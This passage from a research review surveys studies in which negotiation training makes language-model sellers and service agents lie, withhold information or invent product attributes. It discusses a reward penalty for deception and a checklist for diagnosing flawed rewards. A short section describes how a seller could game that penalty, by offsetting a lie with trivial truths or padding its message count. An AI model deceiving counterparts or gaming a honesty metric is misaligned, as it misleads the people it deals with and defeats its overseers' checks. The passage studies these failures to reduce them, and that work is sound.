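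If the training buyers rarely check what the seller says but real buyers often do, training with more realistic buyers would correct the lying. If real buyers rarely check either, lying is the best policy under this reward, and the trainer has to make honesty part of the reward.

Similarly, a seller that skips rereading the final terms loses nothing if the training buyer never changes them. Tabacof and Joglekar's reward deducted about 0.017 for each round after the ninth, so a late check that took an extra round would lower the reward unless it caught a problem.

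Trusting counterparts catch lies less often than distrustful ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* first confirmed that each model knew what a customer was owed, then gave it a business reason to refuse. Among the 11 models that lied most, distrustful simulated customers caught 72% of the lies and trusting ones caught 32%. The models lied about equally often to both.

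Miceli-Barone and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that negotiation training reduces honesty. They trained Qwen3-8B to buy or sell household goods, with its share of the surplus as the only negotiation reward. GPT-5.2 then rated how truthful the model was about its own price limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness even against its own interest. The rating fell by 0.35 for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller in the setting each model had trained in. In one run, the trained seller pushed the average price above the most the untrained buyer should have paid.

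Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that maximizing profit is enough to produce deception, but their measurements support a narrower conclusion because they cover one base model and depend on one judge. A rating between 1 and 2 means misleading or withholding information, which doesn't necessarily involve lying. In an example from a related run, the trained model's messages were almost the same as the untrained model's, but its offers were more extreme. Part of the drop in the ratings may therefore reflect tougher bargaining rather than more false statements.

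Other experiments found no clear increase in lying. The customer-service study used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to reach outcomes that favored the company, and the model's rate of lying went from 51% to 53%, well within the margin of error. That training lasted only 50 steps, so longer training might have had more effect. Training the model to imitate conversations in which customers got what they were owed reduced the rate to 40%.

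Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model to persuade buyers to visit a house. When they trained for the task reward alone, deception barely changed, rising from 0.42 to 0.44. But task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the result is weak evidence of how successful training would affect deception.

Evidence from nearby settings is mixed. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized models to write sales pitches and got 6.3% more sales along with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. *EvoEmo* (2025) observed manipulation and deception by sellers selected only for their payoff. It attributes this behavior to a payoff that ignores how the seller gets its price, an explanation that is plausible but partly an inference. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents lied more often when explicitly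 permitted to deceive, but the strongest group won less often, 66% of the time compared with 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception.

Telling a model to be honest may not be enough. Simulated merchants in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) invented product attributes at rates of 43% to 93% under pressure to win, despite various instructions to be honest. The paper proposes penalizing the merchant's reputation instead.

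Abdulhai and colleagues put a penalty for deception into the reward itself. Let $\phi$ be the true facts about the house, $b_0$ and $b_n$ the buyer's beliefs before and after the conversation, and $n$ the number of messages from the seller. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

The metric measures how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs ended up, per message, as estimated by a language model. Training to minimize it reduced deception from 0.42 in the starting model to 0.11. The standard instruction-tuned version scored 0.49. Task reward also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40.

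A seller could cheat this formula in two ways. It could offset a lie about the roof with a true but unimportant fact about the garden, or add harmless messages so that the same lie is averaged over a larger $n$. Weighting facts by their importance and using the total instead of the average per message would make both harder.

### Telling noise, generous opponents and a flawed reward apart

Several of these problems can occur in the same training run. The reward comes first, because the later comparisons rely on it.

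1. **Test the reward by hand.** Write pairs of short episodes in which one is clearly better, such as refusing 45 and accepting 45, or an honest sale and the same sale won by a lie. If the worse episode scores as high as the better one, the reward is flawed.
2. **Repeat the choice with the training buyers.** Take one fixed seller that discloses and one that probes, run both many times with the same buyer setups, and compare their average rewards. If training favored the one with the lower average, the training buyers aren't to blame. Repeat the training with new random seeds and smaller steps to test for noise and early commitment. Then remove any success filter or division by the standard deviation, which can cause the same error without noise.
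3. **Change the buyers.** Run the same two sellers against buyers from several model families, and against people if possible, and report each kind of buyer separately. If the seller that does better with the training buyers does worse with buyers like those in the real market, the training buyers were unrepresentative, and probably too generous. Repeated setups count as less evidence than new ones. Tabacof and Joglekar treated their 1,152 negotiations per seller as 64 independent clusters, because the negotiations reused 64 random seeds.
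4. **Measure conduct separately from the reward.** Count loss-making deals, false statements and skipped checks, and read some of the transcripts. If the reward rises with every kind of buyer while these get worse, the reward is leaving out something that matters.
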